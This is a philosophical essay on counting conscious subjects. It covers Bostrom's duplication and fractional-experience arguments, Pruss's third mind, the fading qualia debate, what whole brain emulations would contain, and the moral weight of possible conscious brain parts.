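Bostrom could find only one explicit defender of Unification, Arnold Zuboff, who believes that there is just one subject in the whole universe. Zuboff (1990) imagines two brains at opposite ends of an operating table, both receiving identical stimulation. Surgeons swap matching pieces until the brains have exchanged all their matter. No single swap seems to move you to the other end of the table, yet all your original matter ends up there. Zuboff concludes that you were at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that Duplication fits this story too, because at every stage there is one experience at each end of the table, whichever brain we call yours.

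Closer To Truth's *Zuboff's Universalism* quotes a better argument for Unification from Zuboff. He compares an experience to a novel, which remains one novel however many copies are printed. If an experience is a pattern and the material doesn't matter, as functionalists tend to think, a second brain with the same pattern might be another copy of the same experience.

This comparison also suggests an answer to Bostrom's arguments. There is only one novel, but we can count its copies. Similarly, a defender of Unification could count an experience's occurrences when judging how bad a pain is or how common a reading is. Torture would then add an occurrence of pain, and readings of 2.7 would occur more often than readings of 3.1.

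But Bostrom suggests that the meaning of Duplication includes its implications for ethics and evidence. A version of Unification that counts occurrences has the same implications, so it differs from Duplication largely in wording. The version that counts each experience only once for every purpose is clearly different, but it has the consequences Bostrom describes, which are a good reason to accept Duplication or something equivalent.

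### Splitting one computer into two

If copying a brain creates a second experience, that experience must begin at some stage of the process. To find out when, Bostrom assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious. He imagines turning one such computer into two, starting with a single copper wire:

1. A signal travels along the wire.
2. We imagine a plane that divides the wire lengthwise. No current happens to cross it.
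3. We insert a thin sheet of insulation along the plane.
4. We cut through the insulation and move the two halves far apart.

We then do the same with every other component. There is one stream of experience at the beginning and, if Duplication is true, two at the end. Imagining a plane changes nothing, and step 4 only separates things that already work independently. Bostrom concludes that the second stream begins at step 3.

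The insulation changes only what the current would do in other circumstances, because no current was crossing the plane. Before step 3, if something had blocked one half of the wire, the current would have flowed around the blockage through the other half. After step 3, the two halves of the computer could process different inputs. Bostrom infers that the number of minds depends partly on facts like these. Someone who thinks only actual activity matters would have to reject this and explain why there were not two streams from the start.

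Engineers could also insulate the computer gradually. Suppose they first double each logic gate, a component that performs one simple operation, but merge the outputs of each pair before they reach the next gate. There is still only one stream of experience, because a single gate is too simple to have an experience of its own. The engineers then lengthen the duplicated stretches that run separately before merging, first to thousands of gates and finally to the whole computer. At some point, a stretch may become complex enough to support part of the original experience, such as hearing a sound. There would then be two experiences of the sound but only one of everything else. In this case, duplication is a matter of degree because more or less of the stream can exist twice.

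Bostrom tests whether part of a brain has its own experience by asking whether it would have one if it existed alone. This assumes that a part doesn't stop being conscious when it joins something larger, so someone who accepts maximality can reject the test. Even if the test is right, doubling a circuit in a brain adds experience only if the two copies work independently and each is complex enough to be conscious.

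The engineers could instead put a very thin insulator through the whole computer and gradually thicken it. Bostrom treats imperfect insulators as devices that let each signal across with probability P. If P is high and the devices keep switching at random, signals can usually cross, so the two halves don't work independently. But every device might, by an extraordinary coincidence, block every signal during a particular run. Bostrom doubts that such a lucky separation fully creates two computers, because running a program seems to require some reliability. Since reliability comes in degrees, perhaps duplication does too. In this case, every part of the experience would be duplicated to the same degree, and there might be, say, 1.78 experiences.

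### Where the fraction comes from

Even if we reject Duplication, fractions can still arise in a single computer with unreliable parts. An AND gate should output 1 when both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a gate follows this rule 95 per cent of the time and otherwise outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability. Half of the random outputs will be correct, so the gate gives the right output 97.5 per cent of the time.

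Over 20 operations, the chance of getting every output right is about 60 per cent (0.975²⁰), but the chance that the gate never malfunctions is only about 36 per cent (0.95²⁰). In the remaining 24 per cent of runs, every output is right, but at least one is right by luck. If the malfunctions come from a device that sometimes disables an otherwise reliable gate, Bostrom thinks that the program really is run when there are no malfunctions, while a lucky run only imitates it. Each run either counts or does not, so this case does not yet involve fractional amounts of experience.

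The fractions appear with gates that have chance built into their normal operation. Bostrom gives these probabilities:

| Inputs | Chance of output 0 | Chance of output 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Suppose a computer built from gates that are each right 99 per cent of the time happens to produce the right output at every step. If the run has 1,000 operations, the chance of this is about 1 in 23,000. Now imagine a series of computers with less and less reliable gates, right 90 per cent of the time, and so on down to 50 per cent, where the outputs don't depend on the inputs. For each computer, we look only at runs in which every output is right.

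With perfectly reliable gates, the computer runs the program and the whole experience occurs. At 50 per cent reliability, the outputs are random and only happen to match the program, so Bostrom thinks no experience occurs. Between these extremes, there is no reason for one part of the experience to disappear before another, since all the gates are equally unreliable. He also finds it implausible that the whole experience would disappear at an exact level of reliability. He concludes that the amount of experience falls smoothly as the gates become less reliable, so a computer might produce 0.85 of a mind.

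Bostrom doesn't give a formula for this amount. One simple rule would be to subtract the chance that a gate wrongly outputs 1 from the chance that it correctly outputs 1, which measures how strongly its output depends on its inputs. Another would be to square that difference.

| Chance that each gate is right | Amount by the simple rule | Amount by the squared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
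| 0.925 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Both rules make the amount of experience fall smoothly from one to zero, and Bostrom's argument gives no reason to prefer either rule. It therefore supports the claim that fractional amounts exist better than it supports any particular fraction. These amounts measure how much experience occurs in a run that has already succeeded, and are not probabilities.

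An opponent could say that every successful run produces the whole experience, because the outputs are the same in all of them. That opponent would then have to accept that coin tosses could produce a mind if they happened to match its program. Bostrom discusses another possibility, that there is no fact about whether an unreliable computer runs the program. He thinks we could still use fractional numbers to describe such cases more precisely.

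### Subjects, amounts and intensity

The amount of an experience is different from its *intensity*, or how strong it feels. It can also differ from the number of subjects who have the experience. In the table, one unit is one ordinary occurrence of a headache.

| Case | Subjects | Amount | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person has a mild headache | 1 | 1 | Mild |
| One person has a severe headache | 1 | 1 | Severe |
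| Two identical brains have mild headaches, if Duplication is true | 2 | 2 | Mild |
| A hemisphere and the whole person share one mild headache | 2 | 1 | Mild |
| An unreliable computer produces 0.85 of a mild headache | 0.85, or 1 if subjects must be whole | 0.85 | Mild |

The shared headache is possible on Roelofs's view, described in the previous section, that a part and a whole can have the very same experience. In the last case, the headache feels exactly as it would in a reliable computer. Bostrom says that reducing a pain from 1 unit to 0.3 reduces the amount of pain in the same sense as reducing the number of people who feel it from two to one.

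That comparison is hard to understand when only one subject is involved. When one of two people in pain recovers, that person's experience changes, but nobody notices a difference if the amount of one person's pain falls to 0.3 units and the pain feels the same. Bostrom can fairly reply that the person also wouldn't notice if a distant duplicate of them stopped existing, even though there would be less pain in the world. So fractional amounts are coherent if he is right that amounts can vary continuously.

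### Pruss's third mind

When Bostrom separates one computer into two, he counts two minds at the end. Pruss (2004), in *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, argues that functionalists should count three. He describes a mind as a system of boxes that have inputs, outputs and internal states, and takes functionalism to mean that anything with the same organisation as a mind is also a mind. His argument goes like this:

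1. A is a mind, and A\* is a distant duplicate with exactly the same history.
2. We can treat each box in A and its twin in A\* as a single larger box. The larger box is in a given state when both twins are in that state, and it is broken if they ever differ.
3. These larger boxes form a system, A\*\*, with the same organisation and history as A.
4. So, if functionalism is true, A\*\* is also a mind.

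Copying one mind would therefore give us three minds, which Pruss thinks is absurd.

A functionalist could exclude A\*\* by saying that a mind cannot contain another mind. Pruss answers with an example in which a tiny intelligent creature replaces a small part of someone's brain and does that part's job while thinking its own thoughts. We would naturally say that both the creature and the person have minds. A functionalist could instead say that A and A\* are not minds because they are parts of A\*\*. But then copying a mind would leave only one mind, which seems just as wrong.

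Another objection is that the two halves of A\*\* do not interact. Pruss answers by connecting their inputs and outputs so that both halves always receive and send the same signals. He also imagines someone who watches both halves and will blow them up if they ever differ. The watcher gives A\*\* a more obvious way to break, but it is hard to believe that someone who never has to do anything could create a mind by watching.

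A functionalist could reply that organisation determines what kind of mind there is, and that there are as many minds as there are physical systems with that organisation. But A\*\* is also a physical system with that organisation, so the functionalist still needs a rule for deciding which systems to count.

Bostrom's divided wire suggests a way to count minds. For each program, we could count the largest number of non-overlapping systems that could each run it on different inputs without affecting the others. This gives two minds for A and A\*, and no third for A\*\*, because it overlaps with both. It gives one mind for a computer whose doubled gates have merged outputs, and two once the insulation is complete. It also lets us count the creature in the brain separately from the person, because they run different programs. In Unger's problem of the many, it would give one mind instead of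 billions.

A drawback of this rule is that a system can have the organisation of a mind without being counted as one. Pruss is therefore right that functional organisation alone doesn't determine the number of minds. However, a functionalist can avoid his absurd result by also considering which physical systems work independently. This extra condition is not obviously arbitrary, because independence allows two computers to do different things.

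Pruss could object that independence comes gradually. He imagines a computer with doubled chips and asks how many connections between the two sets someone must cut before there are two minds. He thinks there is no principled answer, especially since the second mind must either have the same sophisticated thoughts as the first or not think at all. One possible answer, based on Bostrom's case of growing parallel stretches, is that some experiences become double before others. This assumes that a stretch can have experiences of its own, which is disputed.

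Even if A\*\* is a third subject, it may not add any experience. On Roelofs's view, A\*\* could share the experiences of A and A\*. There would then be three subjects but only two occurrences of each experience, so someone worried about the amount of pain would have less reason to care about the third subject.

Pruss's argument also applies only to deterministic systems. If two of Bostrom's 99 per cent gates work side by side, they give different outputs 1.98 per cent of the time (2 × 0.99 × 0.01). The pair would count as broken, although a single gate would not, so A\*\* would not have the same organisation as A. Pruss admits he has no solution to this problem. But a functionalist who relied on it to reject his argument would have to say that no deterministic system could be conscious, a much stronger claim than that human brains involve chance.

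### Replacing neurons with chips

*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) also relies on gradual changes to argue that the material of a brain does not matter to its experience. It defends *organisational invariance*, the principle that systems with the same detailed functional organisation have exactly similar experiences. To test this principle, Chalmers imagines a silicon copy of his brain, called Robot, that has the same organisation but feels nothing.

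Engineers could turn Chalmers into a copy of Robot by replacing his neurons one at a time with chips that do the same jobs. Suppose he starts out at a basketball game, looking at bright red and yellow uniforms. If Robot feels nothing, Chalmers's experience must either vanish suddenly or fade as the neurons are replaced. Chalmers thinks a sudden loss is very unlikely, because replacing a single neuron would have to end a rich experience, and no known fundamental law of nature contains a jump like that.

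If the experience fades, there must be someone in between, whom Chalmers calls Joe. Joe sees only a faint pink, but he still says and judges that he sees bright red, because his brain's organisation has not changed. Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational, conscious being could be so wrong about everything he experiences. He concludes that Robot would probably be conscious.

The argument assumes that people are usually right about their own experiences. Chalmers says this is true in every familiar case, but those cases would not include any hidden qualia. Still, Joe's mistake would be much more extreme than failing to notice a faint background experience.

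Bostrom thinks Chalmers overlooks a way for experience to fade without Joe being wrong about what he experiences. Joe's experience of red could stay bright while the amount of experience fell from one towards zero. Bostrom claims only to have weakened one argument for organisational invariance, and his point does not show that the principle is false.

In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) objects that Bostrom must explain what happens at the end of the series. If experience keeps the same quality however far the amount falls, Robot is still conscious. If the quality stays the same until the last step and then disappears, experience vanishes suddenly. Bostrom could reply that the amount might approach zero smoothly. For example, if each of 86 billion neurons contributed equally, replacing the last one would remove only one 86-billionth of the original amount.

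That would avoid a jump in the amount of experience, but Bostrom would still have to explain why the chips reduce it. In his own example, the amount falls because the gates become less reliable, whereas Chalmers's chips work as well as the neurons they replace.

### Mogensen's alternative

Mogensen suggests that it may become unclear whether Joe has any experience. Suppose the experience of watching the game is a particular pattern of activity across the brain, and that only biological tissue can support the experience. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that the pattern is *brain* activity. At first, Joe definitely has the original vivid experience. Later there is no fact about whether he has it, and by the end he definitely does not. He never has a faded experience, so he is never both definitely conscious and wrong about what he feels.

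Bostrom proposes that there is less experience, whereas on Mogensen's view it is less true that there is any. In an earlier version of the article, *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2024) points out that "Someone is in pain" is presumably no truer when two people are in pain than when only one is.

Some philosophers think that every vague word has an exact boundary, even if nobody can know where it is. If they are right, one replacement must end Joe's experience. Mogensen argues that this is less strange than it sounds. If someone writes a sentence about bright yellow socks again and again, pressing more lightly each time, the writing becomes fainter but still describes equally bright socks, until there is no sentence left. Similarly, the brain activity behind an experience might gradually deteriorate while still representing bright red. The analogy makes such an ending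 easier to understand, but it is not evidence that experience works this way.

Mogensen's reply is harder to defend if engineers start by replacing all the neurons that process vision with chips. Joe would then seem to lose his visual experience but keep the rest, and he would still insist that he could see. Chalmers finds this kind of mistake implausible. To avoid it, Mogensen assumes *neural holism*, the view that activity in one part of the network is conscious only as part of a larger pattern that brings information together. The visual chips still contribute to that pattern, so Joe has either all of the original experience or none of it, or there is no fact about which.

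Neural holism conflicts with Zeki's view that activity in a visual area can be conscious by itself. Under holism, a hemisphere could still be conscious if it supported a large enough pattern of its own. Mogensen is confident that consciousness has vague boundaries but, in the 2024 version, goes "back and forth" on whether this kind of holism is believable.

Someone who rejects holism because they accept Lamme's recurrent processing theory would still have reason to doubt Chalmers's argument. The theory allows experiences that a person cannot report, so a conscious person could be wrong about an experience even if their brain was working normally.

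## What an emulation of one brain would contain

A whole brain emulation would replace every neuron with software. If software can be conscious, a perfect emulation of one person's brain would contain as many conscious subjects as the brain did, which may be more than one. If only the whole brain is conscious, the emulation contains one subject. If only the parts are conscious, it may contain many, and the emulated person feels things only in the derivative sense that the parts feel them. If both are conscious, it contains the person and all the conscious parts. If the brain has no definite number of subjects, neither does the emulation.

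A real emulation would leave out any details its engineers thought made no difference. Some of those details might affect what a part of the brain feels, even if they don't affect what the person says.

### Levels of detail

The 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom distinguishes eleven levels at which a computer could model a brain.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | High-level information processing, as in classic AI programs |
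| 2 | Brain regions as modules, and the connections between them |
| 3 | Populations of neurons, with their activity averaged over time |
| 4 | Neurons that fire spikes, and synapses whose states change |
| 5 | Also ion channels, currents and voltages |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals |
| 7 to 10 | Also proteins, how they are arranged, and finally single molecules |
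| 11 | Quantum interactions |

Most experts at the workshop behind the roadmap thought that a successful emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. This assumes *scale separation*, Sandberg and Bostrom's term for when events at a small scale affect the larger scale only in ways that a simpler model can capture. For example, a program can emulate an old computer by copying what the computer did to each bit, without modelling the currents in its circuits. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that whole brain emulation is not feasible if brains lack scale separation.

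The roadmap also ranks kinds of success. An *individual brain emulation* behaves like one particular person and keeps most of that person's memories and skills. A *mind emulation* also has the same kind of experiences the original brain would have had. Sandberg and Bostrom leave mind emulation aside because consciousness raises conceptual problems. Taken literally, their definition of mind emulation covers every experience the brain would have produced, including any that belong to conscious subsystems. But they also describe such an emulation as conscious "in the same way as a normal human being", which suggests they had a single subject in mind.

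An emulation may use different levels of detail in different places, so engineers could model one region neuron by neuron and replace another with a simple module, as long as the person's behaviour stayed the same. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 per cent of the neurons. By that standard, an emulation of a human brain could leave out 8.6 billion neurons, which is more than half as many as the cortex contains.

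### Emulation in 2026

Complete wiring maps exist only for small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten for the worm *C. elegans*, which has roughly 300 neurons, and several for the fruit fly. A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons, appeared in a journal in September 2026, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. Researchers have also mapped pieces of mouse and human cortex, each about one cubic millimetre. By 2025, they had fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in the human piece.

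Models based on the worm's wiring can reproduce some of its basic behaviours in a simulated body. Models of the whole fly brain predict how neurons respond and what some circuits do when a fly feeds or grooms itself. Researchers have also run simulations with nearly as many neurons as a human brain, but these use simplified neurons and mainly test whether the hardware can run a simulation that large. Zanichelli and colleagues think the main thing missing is data, especially recordings of neural activity from the same animals whose wiring researchers have mapped.

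Lifelike behaviour is a poor sign that a model works like the animal. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill and colleagues connected the wiring of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body. They trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements, and the result walked very much like a fly. The network had learned to produce the right movements from the nervous system of an animal that has no legs.

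More ambitious claims need the same caution. The startup Eon Systems says it has connected an emulation of more than 125,000 fly neurons to a virtual body. But The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company had published only the brain model, which came from earlier research, and not the link to the body. People have also posted videos in which the male fly's brain map appeared to play computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that most of the demonstrations he could check did not run all the way from sensation to movement, and he concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly. A human emulation is much further off, probably decades away according to Asimov Press's *Building Brains on a Computer*.

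### One person emulated three ways

Suppose Ada watches a red bus pass and says, "There goes the bus." Engineers then build three models of her that all say the same thing in the same situation. The first copies her brain neuron by neuron. The second replaces each brain region with a module that has the same inputs and outputs. The third matches only her outward behaviour, so it is a simulation and not an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom don't compare these three models, and the conclusions below come from applying the theories of consciousness to them.

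The neuron-by-neuron model contains a counterpart of each hemisphere, of the cerebellum and of V5, the visual area that deals mainly with motion. The parts of each counterpart affect one another as the original parts did in Ada's brain. If functionalism is true and this level of detail is fine enough, anything in Ada's brain that had an experience has a counterpart with the same experience, whether or not Ada could report it.

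This level of detail may be too coarse, however. Mandelbaum, in *Everything and More* (2022), notes that a wiring diagram leaves out chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine, which can change how a neuron fires or silence a whole circuit. In *C. elegans*, these chemicals act on every neuron and synapse. Drugs can make people calm or excited, probably without changing the wiring. Mandelbaum concludes that a functionalist may have to look for the relevant organisation below the level of neurons, which would make emulation much harder.

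If the emulated Ada never became excited, engineers could notice some of these omissions and add the missing chemicals until she did. Her behavior wouldn't help them find omissions in a subsystem whose feelings never influenced what she did or said. They could compare the emulated subsystem's activity with recordings from a real brain, but they would still have to guess which differences mattered to experience.

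In the second model, the modules allow a change that Ada could never notice:

1. Each module sends out the same signals as the region it replaces.
2. So the rest of the model, including the part that controls speech, works as it would have with the original region.
3. The inside of the module can work quite differently from the inside of the region.
4. If the region had an experience that depended on its inner workings, that experience may change or disappear.

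So Ada's reports can stay the same while a conscious part of her is altered or lost.

If only the whole brain is conscious, and its experience depends only on how the regions affect one another, then the second model leaves out no experience. This could follow from global workspace theory, because the modules can still broadcast information about the bus to one another. If Zeki is right that activity within V5 can be an experience of motion, a module that replaces V5 might have a different experience or none.

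Where the engineers draw the boundaries between modules can also affect Ada's own experience. On Lamme's theory, seeing requires signals to loop between visual areas. These loops can continue if each area has its own module, but a single module that replaces all the visual areas might calculate the same outputs without any loops. In that case, Ada would still say she saw the bus, although on Lamme's theory she would not have seen it.

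A module could not simply list the right output for every possible input, because a region's response depends on what it received earlier as well as on its present input. Even if a region had just 100 incoming fibres, each either on or off at ten successive moments, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible histories, or about 10³⁰¹, which is too many for any list. The module would have to calculate its outputs, and the most practical way to do that might resemble what the region does. In that case, some of the region's experiences could survive.

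The third model need not contain anything that corresponds to a region of Ada's brain. Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, describes a brain and its emulation as "black boxes" that share a mind if they always give the same responses. By that standard, the third model has Ada's mind. But Putnam's definition, which Shores quotes, requires a match between the two systems' states that preserves how the states are related. Most functionalists also define a belief partly by its relations to other mental states, and matching behaviour doesn't guarantee any of these relations. The third model might still be conscious if it has a suitable organisation, but we would have no reason to expect it to contain the same subjects as Ada's brain.

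The first model treats each neuron as a black box, the second each region, and the third the whole brain. Functionalists who accept the first model as conscious and reject the third must say how large the boxes can be. The limit may differ between subjects within one brain, because region-sized boxes could be small enough to preserve Ada's experience but too large to preserve V5's.

### Hemispheres on separate machines

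Suppose engineers run the neuron-by-neuron model on two machines, one for each hemisphere. If the machines are fully linked, every signal that would have crossed between the hemispheres arrives on time. Without a link, no signals pass between them, even through a shared body, so each machine needs its own copy of the brainstem and thalamus. A hemisphere without these might fall into slow-wave activity.

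The effect of a slow link could depend on whether the machines wait for each other. Suppose a signal normally takes 10 milliseconds to cross, but the cable takes a second. If the machines wait, the whole emulation runs 100 times more slowly, and everything inside it happens in the usual order. Sandberg and Bostrom allow an emulation to differ from the brain in speed, so a functionalist should give the same answer as for a full link. If the machines don't wait, signals arrive too late to be useful, and the result is more like a damaged corpus callosum.

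The table assumes that the machines do not wait and that a single hemisphere can be conscious. The numbers come from applying each view to this case and are not its supporters' own answers.

| View | Full link | Slow link | No link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace theory | 1 | 1 or 2, depending on how widely information still spreads | 2 |
| Schechter's account of separate minds | 1 | Unclear | 2 |
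| Pinto's single agent | 1 | Probably 1 | Probably 2 |
| Blackmon's overlapping minds | At least 3 | At least 2 | At least 2 |
| Schwitzgebel and Nelson | 1 | Perhaps no definite number | 2 |
| Integrated information theory, on brain-like chips | 1 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Integrated information theory, on ordinary computers | Perhaps none the size of a person | The same | The same |

Pinto's view has to allow for two subjects when there is no link between the machines, although he thinks split-brain patients have only one. He thinks the patients' hemispheres still exchange a little information, whereas the unlinked machines exchange none. It is unclear what Schechter's view implies for the slow link, because the neurons on the two machines still affect one another directly, but too late to jointly produce a decision.

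An emulation would also let engineers build the device that defenders of conscious hemispheres imagine, which supplies one hemisphere with the signals it would have received from the other. Engineers could record everything the right hemisphere sends to the left during a run in which the two are fully linked. They could then switch off the machine running the right hemisphere and play the recording to the left hemisphere. If the emulation contains no randomness and both runs start the same way, the left hemisphere has exactly the same activity in both.

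Even this experiment wouldn't show whether being joined to the right hemisphere changes what the left one feels, because the left hemisphere would send the same words to the speaker both times.

### Why the chips might matter

Under integrated information theory, the answer depends on the machine, because the theory is about how physical parts affect one another. A computer's physical parts are transistors and wires, and the program only describes what they do. Two computers can therefore run the same program but have very different amounts of integrated information, or Φ.

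When neuron A excites neuron B in a brain, a signal travels from one cell to the other. In an ordinary computer emulating that brain, A and B are numbers in memory. The processor reads A's number, works out its effect, writes a new number for B, and moves on to other neurons. Roughly speaking, the memory cells that hold the two numbers never act on each other, so separating them changes nothing and the pair has a Φ of zero. Including the processor gives a system with some Φ, but its parts aren't connected like Ada's brain. They are connected in the same way whether the computer is emulating her brain or adding up a company's wages.

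Tononi and Koch also conclude in their 2015 article that a digital computer would experience next to nothing, even if it ran a faithful simulation of a human brain. Under the theory's exclusion rule, the computer might contain many tiny subjects, such as small circuits in its processor, but none that corresponded to Ada, her left hemisphere or V5. This is a prediction based on how computers are built, because nobody can calculate Φ for an entire computer. According to the theory, a chip could be conscious if its parts acted on one another like neurons.

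A functionalist can reply that A's number does affect B's. The effect passes through the processor, but one neuron's effect on another in a brain passes through intermediate steps too, such as the release of chemicals at a synapse. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, argues that consciousness depends on this pattern of causes and effects, whatever carries it out. He accepts that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. But a simulated computer is a computer, and he thinks being conscious is more like being a computer than like being wet.

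Supporters of integrated information theory can agree with both examples and say that consciousness is like wetness. Chalmers also says we know of no principled difference between biological and non-biological systems that would explain why only the biological ones were conscious. This is a good reply to someone who thinks only living tissue can feel, but it doesn't answer integrated information theory, under which consciousness depends on physical layout and some machines could be conscious. Functionalists need a further argument against that theory, and Chalmers's case for gradual uploading provides one.

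### Gradual uploading and unreported experience

Chalmers's case for gradual uploading extends his argument about replacing neurons with chips, described in the previous section. The process can now replace entire brain areas as well as single neurons, and a separate computer can do their work. He again rejects the idea that consciousness would disappear, either suddenly or gradually, and concludes that the finished upload is probably conscious.

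Replacing a whole brain area might seem a big enough change to end consciousness all at once. Chalmers answers that we could replace the area in ten or more smaller steps and ask again what happens. If we keep dividing the steps, either consciousness fades over several of them, or replacing a single neuron or something even smaller ends it completely.

Supporters of integrated information theory have to accept that Ada could end up describing the bus while feeling nothing. They also have to distinguish two procedures that Chalmers treats alike. Replacing her neurons with chips that act on one another in the same way might preserve her experience, but moving the neurons' work by radio to an ordinary computer would not. If fading is as implausible as Chalmers thinks, this is a serious problem for the theory.

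His argument gives much less reason to think that experiences Ada never reports would survive. His case against a sudden loss still applies to them, since it would be just as strange for V5's experience to depend on a single neuron. But his case against fading relies on it being implausible that Ada could be badly wrong about her own experience. If V5 has experiences that Ada cannot detect, she already has no idea what they are like. They could fade completely without making any of her beliefs less accurate, and V5 presumably has no beliefs that could become false.

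If a hemisphere has experiences of its own and can form beliefs about them, fading would leave it badly mistaken, and the case against fading would apply to it as it does to a person. Chalmers doesn't discuss conscious parts of brains, but his argument seems to count against fading in parts that can form beliefs about their experiences, but not in simpler parts.

Tests during the procedure have the same limitation. In a story by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Shores retells, a surgeon emulates a patient's brain one thin layer at a time. The patient stays awake and tries out each emulated layer, and the surgeon removes the original tissue only if the patient notices no change. This would reveal some mistakes that affected the patient. But if a layer contained a conscious circuit that the patient couldn't detect, she would approve the layer's removal whether or not the emulation preserved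 the circuit's experiences.

Chalmers suggests that people will stop doubting that uploads are conscious when friends and relatives with partly replaced brains behave normally. He may be right about what people will believe, but nobody would interact with the visual area V5 as they do with a friend or relative.

Replacing entire brain areas creates a further difficulty. Engineers could merge two modules into one with the same inputs and outputs, then merge that with a third, and so on until only one was left. Ada's behaviour would never change, so the argument might seem to show that even the model that matched only her behaviour was conscious. Chalmers can avoid this by saying that the merging eventually destroys the internal states that make up her beliefs, so that no one is left to be mistaken. This reply is reasonable, but it means that matching inputs and outputs isn't enough, and that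 the modules must be small enough to preserve whatever forms beliefs.

Someone who accepts Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance for whole persons could still extend it to simpler parts, since it would be odd if a brain's material mattered to V5's experiences but not to Ada's. The extended principle supports the view that V5's experiences would survive in the neuron-by-neuron model, provided that the model includes enough detail. It doesn't support the same view of the modular model, because the module that replaces V5 has the same inputs and outputs but may be organised differently.

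## How much moral weight conscious parts would carry

If parts of a brain can feel pain, one person's headache may hurt more than one subject. The utilitarian Jeremy Bentham held that each individual should count for one and none for more than one. Gottlieb and Fischer point out that this principle doesn't settle how many individuals there are to count, so an animal that contains several subjects may "count for many". The number of subjects could affect how charities divide their money between people and chickens, and whether a surgeon who disconnects a hemisphere harms anyone besides the patient.

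### The expected number of subjects

Conscious subsystems might matter a great deal even if they probably don't exist. Someone who tries to do the most good on average multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, so a small chance of a huge number of subjects can outweigh a large chance of only one. Fischer and colleagues set out this reasoning before arguing against acting on it. They begin by comparing a human with a chicken:

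1. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken's has about 220 million. If there is one conscious subject for every 220 million neurons, a human brain contains roughly 400 subjects and a chicken's contains one.
2. Suppose we give a probability of 0.2 to each premise of the two-premise argument, that some parts would be conscious alone and that they stay conscious inside something larger. The probability that both are true is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04.
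3. If either premise is false, we count one subject per brain. The probability of this is 0.96.
4. The expected number of subjects in a human brain is therefore 0.04 × 400 + 0.96 × 1, or about 17.

So even someone who is 96 per cent sure that the argument fails would expect 17 subjects in a human brain for every one in a chicken's.

Dividing the brain into smaller conscious parts gives a larger total. A human brain could be divided into 8.6 million groups of 10,000 neurons, each about the size of a very small insect's brain. Suppose we assign a probability of 0.05 to each premise and to the claim that the whole brain divides into conscious parts this small. The probability that all three claims are true is then 0.000125, and the expected number of subjects is 0.000125 × 8,600,000 + 0.999875 × 1, or about 1,076, compared with one for an insect with 10,000 neurons.

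The total depends heavily on the size of the parts, which no evidence settles. If a conscious part needs 100,000 neurons instead of 10,000 and the probabilities stay the same, the total falls from 1,076 to about 108.

The calculations also rely on three assumptions about the parts. The first is that the parts are groups of neurons that do not overlap. The second is that they feel pleasure or pain. If only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life better or worse, a part that merely saw red would have no welfare. The third is that the parts feel better or worse when the person reports feeling better or worse. Otherwise, for all we know, curing a headache is as likely to make a part feel worse as better, so the expected effect on the parts is zero.

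There is some reason to doubt that a part's feelings would match those the person reports. If a part's feelings have no effect on behaviour, natural selection would not have made them match. On the other hand, Fischer and colleagues suggest that some neurons may help to produce the suffering a person can report but not the pleasure. Such neurons might be more likely to produce suffering than pleasure in any conscious part they belong to.

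Giving these assumptions their own probabilities greatly reduces the totals. If we give a probability of 0.2 to the claim that the parts have good or bad feelings, and 0.2 to the claim that these feelings follow the person's reports, the total in the chicken comparison falls from 17 to about 1.6. In the insect comparison, two more factors of 0.05 reduce the total from 1,076 to about 3.7.

The number of subjects might also grow more slowly than the number of neurons. Tomasik, in *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, says that if a big brain uses many neurons to transmit a signal that a small brain transmits with one, the number of neurons doesn't matter. He relies on the principle that two versions of your brain deserve equal moral weight if you could not tell from the inside which one you were. This principle is less helpful for conscious subsystems, because a person could not tell from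 the inside whether they had any. Tomasik notes that the principle takes for granted how many of "you" there are, and later called it slightly inadequate.

### Reasons not to act on the total

If human brains contain conscious parts, animal brains probably do too. Fischer and colleagues repeat the calculation with parts of 10,000 neurons and a probability of 0.2 for each of the three claims. A human brain then has about 68,801 expected subjects and a chicken's has about 177. The ratio is 389, almost the same as the ratio of their neurons, which is about 391. This kind of calculation cannot favour the human by more than the neuron ratio, however many parts there are.

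They compare this with estimates of what charities achieve. Campaigns to make companies stop caging hens appear to do between 5,000 and 45,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities, if we value chicken and human welfare equally. Even if the lowest estimate is ten times too high, the campaigns would still do 500 times as much good, which is more than 391. Someone who wants to maximise expected welfare should therefore keep funding the campaigns.

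The margin in that last case is small. Anyone who thinks a chicken's feelings are half as intense as a human's would cut 500 to 250, and the human charities would come out ahead. Fischer and colleagues reply that if there are millions of small parts, the parts have most of the welfare, and they see no reason why a part of a chicken's brain should feel less than a part of the same size in a human's. The reporting person's feelings would have to be millions of times as intense as a part's to outweigh 8.6 million parts. This reply is good when the parts supply nearly all of the expected total, as in the calculation that gives 68,801, but weaker if the parts are few or very unlikely to be conscious.

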